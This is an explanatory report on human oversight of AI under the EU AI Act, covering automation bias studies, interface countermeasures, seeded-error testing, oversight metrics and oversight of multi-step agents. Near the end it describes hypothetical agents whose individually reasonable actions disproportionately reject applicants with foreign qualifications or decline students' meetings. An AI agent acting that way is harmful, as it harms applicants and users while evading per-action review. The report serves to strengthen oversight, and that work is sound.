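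Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the results to algorithm aversion, not automation bias. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Joint Research Centre's team for such experiments, likewise reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". This makes the effect of the generic AI more worrying, because its biased advice shifted the group's decisions even though individuals often disregarded it. The experiment cannot show how much the warning helped, since everyone with the generic AI received it, but the warning did not stop the AI's preferences from influencing their choices.

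People may defer more to an AI system when they know less than it does. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation in two studies. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, so someone who believes that an AI is usually right may look for reasons to agree with it.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants gave their own answer, questioned a language model (GPT-3.5, now several generations old), and then revised their answer if they wished. The researchers had asked the model every question beforehand, and it had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly.

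Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to the model, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its original answers. They reached the correct answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from several replies.

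The overall score implies that participants also got about 100 of the other 576 questions wrong, although the model had originally answered them correctly. Participants introduced more errors than they corrected, so a large number of overrides does not by itself show good oversight.

Results on automation bias differ partly because researchers have tested very different people and tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave experts tasks outside their normal work. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on tasks from their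 own field.

These groups add up to ten studies that found the bias, not nine, so the counts are approximate. The studies also differed in other ways. Many of those that found the bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging a present fact. Still, a provider should be wary of applying results from online workers to benefits officials, who know the rules and must answer for their decisions.

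Experts remain vulnerable to errors of omission. The experiments by Gaudeul and colleagues and by Recchia and colleagues did not test for these errors, because participants always had the AI's advice in front of them. Ziadeh and Knoche note that AI tools for images often mark points of interest, such as a possible tumour. A doctor can easily check the marked spots, but when tired may look only at those.

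### Design countermeasures

#### Asking for the person's judgement first

The interface can hide the software's proposal until the official has entered her own decision, so that she examines the case without knowing which answer to expect. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people rely more on an AI when they see its recommendation before forming a view. Several studies in their survey suggest that forming a view first leads to more accurate decisions.

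Asking people to answer before they consult the model works only if they can form a useful judgement. All participants in the first study by Recchia and colleagues answered first, but their initial answers were barely better than guesses. After conversing with the model, they typically multiplied the odds they gave to its original answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by more than two when it was wrong. Because every participant answered first, the study does not show whether they would have deferred more without this step.

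The main drawback is that cases take longer, because the official has to decide each one before seeing the software's proposal. If this raises the time per case from 10 to 15 minutes, the 670 flagged cases in the earlier example take about 168 hours a week instead of 112. The authority could save time by using the method only for proposed refusals. Officials might also enter a quick guess just to see the proposal, so the log should record how long they took and whether they changed their answer.

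#### Explanations

An explanation can expose a bad reason behind a plausible output, as in the earlier example of a refusal based on the wrong number of children. Explanations can also describe the whole system, for example by listing its known weaknesses and the data its developers used. Ziadeh and Knoche found that such general explanations reduced excessive trust in some studies but only added to the workload in others.

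Showing people an AI's reasons does not necessarily stop them from following a bad one. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the screen showed a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics, so users of the generic AI could see that it gave men a better grade for being men. Their choices still shifted towards men. The explanations may have reduced the AI's influence somewhat, but the researchers did not test the AI without them.

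A different approach is to explain why the output might be wrong. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues had half the participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before they questioned the model. These participants typically multiplied the odds they gave the model's original answer by about 2.9, compared with 5 in the other group. They were also more accurate when that answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

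The planned tests showed no overall gain in accuracy. Participants who read both arguments also had a worse Brier score (0.376 compared with 0.329), which measures how far stated probabilities are from the truth. The model was right in three out of four cases, so some of the extra doubt was misplaced.

This suggests using opposing arguments selectively. The aid software is right 98% of the time overall, so an argument against every proposal would mostly create unnecessary doubt. About 27% of the flagged decisions are wrong, close to the 25% in the experiment, so officials would have more reason to read the case against those proposals.

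Recchia and colleagues tried a less direct form of help in their second study. They had 106 freelancers each answer 48 questions, this time with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's reasoning and its answer, which was correct 75% of the time. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate, such as what a particular word means in Lojban. This group got 73% of the answers right and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts had judged that when the AI was wrong, at least one question in each list could help, but often fewer than half the questions could. An official with a similar list might spend much of her time checking points that were never in doubt.

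A simpler measure is to make the underlying data easier to judge. Ziadeh and Knoche cite a study in which people were better at detecting wrong recommendations when the data came in categories instead of as continuous values. The aid software could therefore display "income above the limit", but it should keep the exact figure beside it, because a family €5 over the limit may deserve a closer look than one €2,000 over.

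#### Uncertainty displays

Unlike general information about reliability, a confidence score can show the official which proposals need the most attention. The freelancers in the second study by Recchia and colleagues knew that the AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", but this gave them no way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

A confidence score for each case is more useful if it is well calibrated, but it can also cause automation bias. Of 1,000 decisions with a confidence score of 95%, about 50 will be wrong even with perfect calibration. An official who stops reading whenever she sees 95% will confirm all 50. If the interface displays only low-confidence warnings, she may treat the absence of a warning as proof that a decision is sound, which leads to errors of omission.

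The provider could reduce this problem by revealing the score only after the official has entered her own judgement. She could then reconsider her judgement if the score disagreed with it, but the score would not affect how carefully she read beforehand. Displaying a score takes little work, but the provider has to keep checking its calibration.

#### Varied friction

Friction is a deliberate obstacle to accepting an output too quickly, such as a short delay or a requirement to give a reason. It gives the official a moment to think, but she may soon get used to it, just as people learn to click through a confirmation box. Varying the friction may slow this process. For example, the software could switch unpredictably between requiring her to identify the document that supports a refusal and requiring her to state what would change the result.

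More time does not guarantee better judgement. The freelancers were asked to spend a total of about 16 hours each on research, and their accuracy still did not exceed the AI's. Recchia and colleagues also found that both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Asking what might be wrong with a proposal is therefore likely to be more useful than setting a timer.

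Aid software makes agreement the easier choice if it demands a written reason for each override but lets reviewers approve its proposals with one click. The authority needs to log the reasons for overrides, so it could ask for reasons for some approvals as well. If each answer takes one minute, asking about all 670 flagged cases would take about 11 hours a week, while asking about a random fifth of them would take just over two.

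#### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake inserted deliberately to test whether overseers are paying attention. It can also help keep them alert, because they learn that the next mistake may come at any time. AESIA recommends a version of this method called forced-error mode. The deployer uses it before the system goes live and again in later training, then analyses how staff responded.

In AESIA's insulin example, the software proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor must notice the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In the aid example, the software proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs, and the official must correct it.

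AESIA confines the mode to test environments because deliberate errors in a live system could lead to real ones. For example, a doctor who missed a deliberate insulin overdose could harm a patient. The restriction also keeps deliberate errors out of the records that the provider uses to monitor the system.

The disadvantage of training exercises is that staff usually know when they are in one. An official who catches nine out of ten errors in an exercise on a quiet morning may catch far fewer on a Friday afternoon with a long queue. If the exercise contains many more errors than her normal work, she will also expect to find them. The exercise can show that she is able to recognise a certain mistake, but it is much weaker evidence of whether she usually does.

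Another weakness of the guide's examples is that they test only errors of commission. To test for omissions, the provider would also have to include wrong decisions that the software presents without an alert. Some correct but surprising proposals would help too, because otherwise an official could do well by rejecting anything unusual.

Airport security offers a compromise between the training room and the live system. Screening equipment can insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tell the screener that the item was a test. The aid authority could similarly add applications from fictional families to the live queue, provided that the payment and letter systems automatically block them. This would depart from the Spanish guide, which is not binding, and the authority would have to test the block thoroughly. Fictional cases would be a poor choice for the insulin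 pump, where a fictional emergency could distract a doctor from a real one.

Fictional cases also take the place of real ones. Suppose officials can review 480 cases a week and recognise 80% of the errors they see. If 5% of the cases are fictional, they review 24 fewer real cases, which would have contained about six errors. To correct as many errors as before, they would have to recognise just over 84% of those in the remaining real cases. Seeding would be worthwhile if it raised their recognition rate above that level, or if what the authority learned about its officials helped it prevent other errors.

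### Procedural remedies

Training is more likely to change an official's behaviour if it teaches her how the particular system she uses fails than if it only explains automation bias. An official who has seen 20 birth certificates that the system misread knows what to look for in the next one. General advice has a weaker record. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, participants typically spent 18 minutes on a tutorial that included ways to cross-examine the model, but they still scored lower than the model did. The study had no group without the tutorial, so participants might have done even worse untrained.

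Half of those participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus for a good questioning strategy, but this made no significant difference to their accuracy either. The bonus depended on whether another AI could improve its score by imitating their strategy, and nobody earned it. A reward for accurate decisions might work better, but an authority would first need to know which decisions were correct.

Feedback may help more than a warning, because an official who wrongly overrides the software every week has no reason to stop without learning of the mistakes. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact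 of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

Rotation can reduce fatigue and boredom. Uber limited its operators' time in the driver's seat for this reason after the Tempe crash. An official could spend two hours reviewing flagged cases and then move to telephone enquiries. But if she moves to another department every month, the authority loses what she has learned about the software's mistakes. Short rotations within a day avoid this, but a small office may not have enough trained people for them.

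Workload limits address overload, a cause of automation bias that training cannot remove. Ziadeh and Knoche report that overloaded people either accept what the AI recommends or avoid using it, and that people rely on it more when a task involves more information. However, limits require more staff time. If officials spend 12 minutes on each case instead of 10, the 670 flagged cases take 134 hours a week, 22 more than before.

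Several of the design measures depend on this limit on daily cases. An official with three minutes per case will enter a careless first judgement, skip the opposing argument and give the same reason every time. The software could make the limit harder to ignore by not assigning more cases to an official who has reached her daily maximum. Without that block, a manager under pressure might ask her to do another 20.

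This partly addresses the mismatch that Laux and Ruschemeier describe. The provider can test how many cases people can review before they begin to miss errors and put that number in the instructions for use, although it cannot hire officials for the authority. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions, so the authority would then have a legal duty to respect the limit.

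## How to tell whether oversight is effective

Article 14 does not define effective oversight. Some researchers define it by what an overseer needs to prevent harm, and others by how much harm she prevents.

### Two definitions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. On their definition, an overseer is effective if and only if she has:

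- causal power, meaning that she can change what the system does or what follows from it, which she cannot do if the stop button is broken or her colleagues ignore her objections;
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it;
- self-control, meaning that she can decide on that action and carry it out, which may be impossible if she is exhausted or the work is so dull that her mind wanders;
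- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk, unlike an official who overturns grants to families she dislikes.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. This helps explain why it is unfair to blame an overseer caught in a moral crumple zone. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how effective oversight must be for a particular use.

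Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three ways to achieve this, in increasing order of difficulty. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy requires the person to correct wrong outputs and leave good ones alone, reliably enough that person and system perform better together than either would alone.

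Suppose an official at the aid authority can override any decision and halt the software without asking permission, but never notices an error. She has the powers to act that Article 14(4) describes, but she confirms every wrongful refusal that reaches her. Sterz and colleagues would call her ineffective because she does not know when to use her powers. Their conditions also help identify the cause. If the screen hides the tax record, she lacks epistemic access. If she can see the record but cannot keep her attention on it, she lacks self-control. If she does not care whether the refusal is right, the problem is her intentions.

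If effective oversight means reducing harm, the same official fails at error detection and therefore at synergy. She could still be effective in a handover, where the software flags a case it cannot decide, because she does not need to notice the problem herself and may decide the case well. Whether she is effective depends on which of these tasks the authority has given her.

The two definitions also call for different evidence. If the software makes no errors for a month, an assessor cannot tell from that month's results whether an official is attentive or approves everything. The assessor would have to examine what the official knows and how she works, or test her with artificial errors. But an official can appear to meet all four conditions in an interview and still miss most errors. Since Article 14 aims to reduce risks, assessors should judge whether oversight is effective by its results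 wherever they can measure them safely. The four conditions are more useful for explaining a bad result, or for judging systems whose failures are too rare or too severe to wait for.

*Don't blame me* (2026) connects the choice of conditions to the purpose of oversight. In its experiment, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. An overseer who is meant to prevent ethically bad outcomes needs knowledge and a real ability to change what happens. These may matter less if an organisation uses oversight mainly to improve performance. An employer that adds a reviewer only to raise the average quality of its shortlists may therefore need less from her than Article 14 requires.

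### Hits and false overrides

An overseer can fail by leaving an error in place or by overturning a correct output. Her hit rate is the share of wrong outputs she corrects, and her false-override rate is the share of correct outputs she overturns.

Suppose the aid authority's officials review all 670 decisions that the software flags in a week. They correct 126 (70%) of the 180 errors and overturn about 25 (5%) of the 490 correct decisions. Of the software's 200 errors that week, 74 remain, including the 20 that it never flagged. Adding the officials' 25 new errors, families receive about 99 wrong decisions instead of 200, so the error rate across all 10,000 applications falls from 2% to about 1%.

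Neither rate means much alone. An official who overturned every flagged decision would have a perfect hit rate, but she would introduce 490 errors while fixing 180. Signal detection theory combines the rates into a measure of sensitivity, called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-override rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.52 and z(5%) is about −1.65. The officials' sensitivity is therefore about 2.17. A value of zero would mean they overturn correct decisions just as often as wrong ones.

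Sensitivity measures how well officials tell good decisions from bad ones, separately from how willing they are to intervene. The officials in the table all have a sensitivity of about 2.2, but different numbers of wrong decisions remain after their review.

| Official's approach | Hit rate | False-override rate | Errors fixed | New errors | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides rarely | 50% | 1.5% | 90 | 7 | 117 |
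| Overrides sometimes | 70% | 5% | 126 | 25 | 99 |
| Overrides readily | 90% | 19% | 162 | 93 | 131 |

The middle approach leaves the fewest wrong decisions, but it may not cause the least harm. Compared with that approach, officials who override readily correct 36 more of the software's errors but introduce about 68 more of their own. That would be worthwhile if each uncorrected error did more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a new one, which could be true if the software's errors are mostly wrongful refusals and the officials' are mostly small overpayments. Training or a better interface can raise officials' sensitivity, and the authority can use its guidance to change how readily they intervene.

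Review can also make decisions worse. The queue of flagged decisions contains 490 correct decisions and 180 errors, so if officials overturned a random 10%, they would fix 18 errors and introduce 49. Review reduces the number of errors only if the hit rate is more than about 2.7 times the false-override rate.

To calculate these rates, someone has to know which decisions were right. An organisation can start by auditing a sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed with the software.

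*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends such an audit as a way to find rubber-stamping, and the audit can be quite small. The officials in the example agree with about 520 flagged decisions a week, and 54 of these, or about 10%, are wrong. If the officials approved everything unread, about 27% of their agreements would be wrong. An auditor who decided 50 of these cases again would expect to find about five errors if the officials were careful and 13 if they approved everything unread.

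The two rates leave out some aspects of performance. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring detection, the quality of the intervention, time, cognitive load and recovery. An official might correctly override a refusal of aid to a family but then enter the wrong amount. A count of overrides would record this as a success, although the family would still receive the wrong payment.

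### Checklists and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways to assess compliance with Article 14. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that:

- someone has made the overseer aware of her tendency to trust AI outputs too much;
- her training enables her to understand what the system can and cannot do;
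- the system has a stop button that she can use.

In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers detect errors, intervene when necessary and override the right outputs. The researchers could also compare several interfaces or kinds of training to see which works best.

The official who never notices an error would fail the experiment, but she could pass all three checks if the auditor judged her training by its syllabus. A checklist is cheap and lets an auditor compare organisations, but it is hard to make complete. As Langer and colleagues point out, an auditor could keep adding items about the overseer's skills, the length of her shifts or the design of her job.

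Current methods for assessing human oversight lean towards controls rather than tests. In their mapping from the AI Act to technical checks, Buscemi and colleagues class all seven of their oversight methods as controls, whereas five of their seven methods for technical robustness are tests. Three of the oversight methods address a different question, namely whether users can consent to the AI, set preferences or switch functions off.

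An assessor can do more than the mapping specifies. Buscemi and colleagues regard controls and tests as complementary and do not claim that their list is exhaustive. One of their methods is assessing whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. An assessor could do this by reading a job description, or by giving the operators some wrong outputs and counting how many they correct.

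*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends an approach between the two, which is to test explicitly whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to exercise independent judgement. For the aid authority, an assessor could measure the minutes available for each case, check which documents the officials can open, and find out what happened to the last official who halted the software. These tests could show that the task is impossible before anyone pays for an experiment, but they would not show how many errors the officials catch.

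Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But an official can clearly pass a checklist and still never notice an error, so where mistakes can cause serious harm, an experiment is worth running even if the checklist raises no concerns.

Experiments require people who know how to design studies and interpret results, and findings from one workplace may not apply to another. Some requirements, such as fairness, also have conflicting definitions, so there is no agreed right answer to test against. The aid authority could ask several experts to decide each test case independently and use only the cases on which they agree. That would give the test reliable correct answers, but it would exclude difficult hardship cases, where an official's judgement may matter most.

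Langer and colleagues warn that until there are concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify whatever it already does as the best possible option. An authority can guard against this by setting its targets for hits and false overrides before the test.

### How many errors a test needs

Even a perfect result proves little if the test is short. Suppose an official catches all 14 seeded errors in a test. If her true catch rate were 80%, the probability of this result would be 0.8¹⁴, or about 4.4%. An assessor can therefore be 95% confident that her catch rate is above 80%. Supporting a stronger claim requires many more seeded errors, and even more if she misses one.

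| Catch rate to establish with 95% confidence | Seeded errors needed if she catches all | Seeded errors needed if she misses one |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

The test must also include correct cases. If 27% of the test cases contain errors, as in the aid authority's flagged queue, a test with 14 errors has about 52 cases and takes almost nine hours at ten minutes per case. A test with 59 errors has about 220 cases and takes about 37 hours. Giving the longer test to four officials after each of four updates a year would take nearly 590 hours, about a tenth of the time the authority spends reviewing flags.

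A short test also fails many good overseers. An official with a true catch rate of 90% has only a 23% chance of catching all 14 errors in a test, so a rule that allowed no misses would usually reject her. The authority could use a longer test that allows some misses, but it would have to set the number allowed beforehand.

These calculations assume that the seeded errors are independent and representative of the errors the official will meet. Her results on fourteen misread birth certificates provide almost no evidence about whether she would notice a misapplied income rule. To establish a catch rate above 80% for each of five kinds of error, the authority needs her to catch 14 of each kind, or 70 in all. Pooling results from several officials saves time, but it can hide one person who misses almost everything.

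Comparing two interfaces takes even more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the hit rate from 70% to 80%, researchers would need roughly 290 errors for each interface. With the same mix of cases, reviewers would spend about 360 hours on the two interfaces together. A small deployer would struggle to pay for that time alone, whereas a provider can spread the cost across many customers. It therefore makes sense for providers to compare designs and for deployers to run shorter tests on their own staff.

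### When outsiders can see only procedure

If nobody pays for such tests, outsiders can judge oversight only by its procedures. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) builds a formal model on this premise. Bauer argues that regulators are no better than clients at verifying an overseer's ability, and that procedure is a poor proxy for it. The model examines whether companies could use contracts to prove what regulators and clients cannot see, but it does not describe inspections.

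In the model, a provider sells work produced with AI, and its staff can rescue the work when the AI fails. To show that its staff are capable, the provider promises to pay the client if the work fails. A provider with incapable staff would have to pay too often, so a large enough promised payment can distinguish providers with capable staff from those without.

Clients can prove only some failures, so the promised payment has to exceed the loss. If a client can prove 68% of failures and each failure costs €10,000, the payment must be at least about €14,700 to compensate the client on average. The provider needs enough capital or insurance to pay that sum, and a court must be willing to enforce it.

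Bauer makes three main assumptions about the courts and the cases:

- Courts enforce a payment above the actual loss only if they recognise keeping staff capable as a legitimate interest. Otherwise they enforce compensation for the loss alone.
- They recognise this interest only if the promise would distinguish capable providers at the level of payment that the market expects courts to enforce.
- Cases differ in how easily clients can prove a failure, and in how far the AI that produces the work and the AI that checks it rely on the same underlying model.

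These assumptions make the law depend on what people expect of it. Let m be the payment that the market expects courts to enforce, as a multiple of the loss. The next expected multiple is then

m′ = 1 + λF(m)

where λ is the most that courts would add to compensation and F(m) is the share of cases in which a multiple of m is large enough to distinguish capable providers. In Bauer's calibration for England, λ is 3. If the market starts by expecting more than about 1.77 times the loss, expectations rise to four times the loss. If it starts below that point, they fall until courts enforce only the loss itself. No promise can then prove that a provider's staff are capable. A deep and long withdrawal of insurance could push the market below the tipping point, and restoring the insurance would not bring it back.

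Bauer calibrated the model from legal sources and an earlier paper instead of estimating it from data. He knows of no court that has recognised maintaining professional capability as a legitimate interest. A computer proof assistant verified part of the mathematics but could not check the assumptions about judges. Bauer discloses that he runs a compliance advisory firm.

The assumption about when courts recognise the interest is especially doubtful, because a judge would have to decide whether a whole class of promises could be used to tell good providers from bad ones. The premise about regulators is also too strong, because a regulator can observe ability directly by requiring a test with deliberately planted errors, although such tests are expensive. The model is therefore most relevant where tests are impractical, and it gives a reason to make tests cheaper.

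### Whether people improve on the system

Even if an overseer meets all the conditions and passes a test, she and the software may perform worse together than the software would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyses 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

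Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The average differences were +0.64 and −0.23 in Hedges' g, which expresses a gap in performance in standard deviations. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, with an average gain of 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by an average of 0.54.

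One experiment in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis used the same design for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

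*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer experiments with generative AI. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because it rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

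These results cast serious doubt on the assumption that giving a human the final decision automatically improves accuracy. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, an arrangement similar to the one Spain's AI supervision agency usually recommends for high-risk systems.

However, the results do not show that oversight fails to reduce harm. The analyses measured average performance and tested for synergy, the most demanding of the three aims that Gaube and colleagues describe. An overseer who makes a few extra small mistakes but prevents a fatal insulin dose could lower the average and still be worth having. Using the software alone may also not be an option. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the combination with people alone can be useful where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation.

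Many of the experiments also gave people and AI the same task, instead of giving people the cases where they could add most. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of the work in advance. Their average effect was positive, but too uncertain to rule out no effect. The 2026 analysis found that dividing the work was associated with better results, but presents this as a hypothesis for future experiments.

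The aid authority's invented figures illustrate why such a division could help. The software is right in about 73% of flagged cases, and review raises this to 88%. If the same officials reviewed the unflagged cases with the same hit and false-override rates, they would correct 14 errors but introduce about 466.

### Oversight as cover for flawed systems

Koulu warned that oversight could become an empty formality that justifies the use of algorithms. Green (2021) made a similar argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* after examining 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

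Green argues that human oversight policies assume people can reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes, which most evidence contradicts. He cites studies in which American judges often overrode risk scores to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The judges had real power to override the algorithm, but their overrides introduced new errors and biases.

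Green sees human oversight policies as a loophole through which governments can adopt flawed algorithms. He argues that officials who believe human review will catch an algorithm's errors will worry less about whether the algorithm is good enough to use. Agencies and suppliers can then praise the algorithm when it works and blame the reviewer when it does not.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to deal with the score's possible errors and biases. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning contradictory because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it may not affect them.

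In another example, Detroit police wrongfully arrested someone after relying on an incorrect facial recognition match. The city's police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A calculation supports Green's view that reviewers cannot make up for such an inaccurate system. At that error rate, an officer who rejected 90% of false matches and only 5% of true ones would confirm about 13 of every 100 matches, and nearly ten of those 13 would be wrong.

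Article 14(5) requires a second officer for remote biometric identification. If the two made independent mistakes at the same rates, they would both confirm about five matches, of which about one would be wrong. But two officers looking at the same blurred photograph are likely to make the same mistake, so the real improvement would be smaller.

Sterz and colleagues are less pessimistic about the evidence. They point to cases in which operators did identify automated errors, and to designs that divide the work between people and software better. In one design, the software produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, it is used automatically; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from this set.

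Green accepts that better design might improve oversight, and treats the size of any improvement as an open empirical question. His criticism applies only to human oversight as he defines it, which is judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. That definition doesn't cover an analyst who discovers that the aid software makes more errors with foreign documents, and we can learn little about her work from evidence about judges who override individual scores.

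The AI Act partly addresses the criticism that human oversight legitimises bad systems, because it requires accuracy, data quality and risk management as well as oversight. A provider cannot lawfully use a reviewer to excuse a system that fails those requirements. But most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance, and a provider that overestimates its reviewers may accept a higher risk of error in the software.

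Green proposes replacing this trust in reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, a government agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency would publish this justification, and the public would have to review and approve it before the agency could use the algorithm. Promising that a person would make the final decision would not make up for missing evidence.

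For the aid authority, this would mean testing officials on seeded errors before the software decided its first real application. Article 27 of the AI Act requires a description of oversight measures, but not evidence that they work. The authority could include its hit and false-override rates in that description. It would then have to explain why it considered 99 wrong decisions a week acceptable, and who would help the families affected.

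## Oversight of AI agents that take many actions

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with software tools, such as an email account, a calendar or a database. CV-sorting software only ranks applicants for a recruiter, while an agent given the goal of filling a post could also ask for missing documents, book interviews and send rejections, choosing each step based on the result of the previous one.

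The EU AI Act does not mention agents, but its definition of an AI system covers them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the definition includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. As of April 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents and described its views on them as "only preliminary".

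### Why agents strain Article 14

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret and override a system's output, which is easiest when the system presents one result at a time. If 400 people apply for a job and a hiring agent takes ten actions for each application, it takes 4,000 actions in all. A recruiter who spent 15 seconds approving each one would need almost 17 hours and would have time to do little more than read each request.

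Harm can also come from a sequence of individually harmless steps. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that manages a researcher's correspondence. It has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already taken, so no single refusal reveals the problem. Over a week, however, the refusals fall disproportionately on her students, who tend to ask at short notice, although she considers supervising them a central duty.

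The hiring agent could do something similar. Of the 400 applicants, 80 have foreign qualifications. The agent asks 60 of them for a certified translation within 48 hours, and 40 miss the deadline. It asks 32 of the other 320 for a missing page, and eight miss the deadline. It then rejects all 48 applications as incomplete. The agent has now rejected half of the applicants with foreign qualifications and 2.5% of the rest, even though every request was reasonable and every rejection letter gives a true reason.

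No one knows in advance which sequence of actions an agent will take. Nannini and colleagues calculate that an agent with *k* tools can take up to *kⁿ* paths in *n* steps. With ten tools and six steps, that is a million paths, far too many for a provider to test one by one before selling the agent.

### When an agent is high-risk

An agent's use determines whether it is high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. An agent that summarises meeting notes may have to meet only transparency duties. If a company uses the same technology to screen job applicants, the system falls under the employment heading of Annex III, and Article 14 applies in full.

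A provider might try to avoid this by splitting the hiring agent into three products that separately read applications, rank them and send emails. The Commission's draft guidelines would prevent this. According to Mondaq, they treat linked systems as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The same principle covers agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The email product would therefore need human oversight too, even though sending an email is an ordinary task.

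This approach suits the translation example, where the harm comes from how the components work together. It doesn't settle who is responsible if three companies supply the components. Nannini and colleagues note that an agent directing three specialised agents could count as one system or four for conformity assessment, depending on whether their makers place them on the market separately.

### A hiring agent, action by action

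The right control for an action depends on how easily the employer can reverse the action and how much it affects the applicant. Besides using approval gates and veto windows, the employer can set fixed limits on what the agent can do and review actions after they take effect.

| Action | Can the employer reverse it? | Effect on the applicant | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an application and extract qualifications | Yes | None until another action uses the result | Later review of a sample |
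| Ask for a missing document | Mostly, by extending the deadline | Small if there is enough time | Fixed limit: at least seven days and one reminder |
| Rank the applicants | Yes, until someone acts on the ranking | Potentially large | Later review of the whole round, before any rejection goes out |
| Change the ranking criteria | Yes, until someone acts on the new ranking | Potentially large, for every applicant | Approval gate |
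| Invite someone to an interview | Yes, with some embarrassment | Favourable | Veto window of one working day |
| Send a rejection | Often too late | Large | Approval gate |
| Delete an application | No | Large, and it destroys evidence | Fixed limit: the agent has no delete function |

Rejections need human approval before the agent sends them, because an applicant may accept another job before the employer corrects a mistake. With 400 applicants and 60 interview places, the employer will reject 340 people. Reviewing each rejection for three minutes takes 17 hours, about as long as approving all 4,000 of the agent's actions at 15 seconds each, but the recruiter spends that time reading applications rather than approving routine steps such as opening a file.

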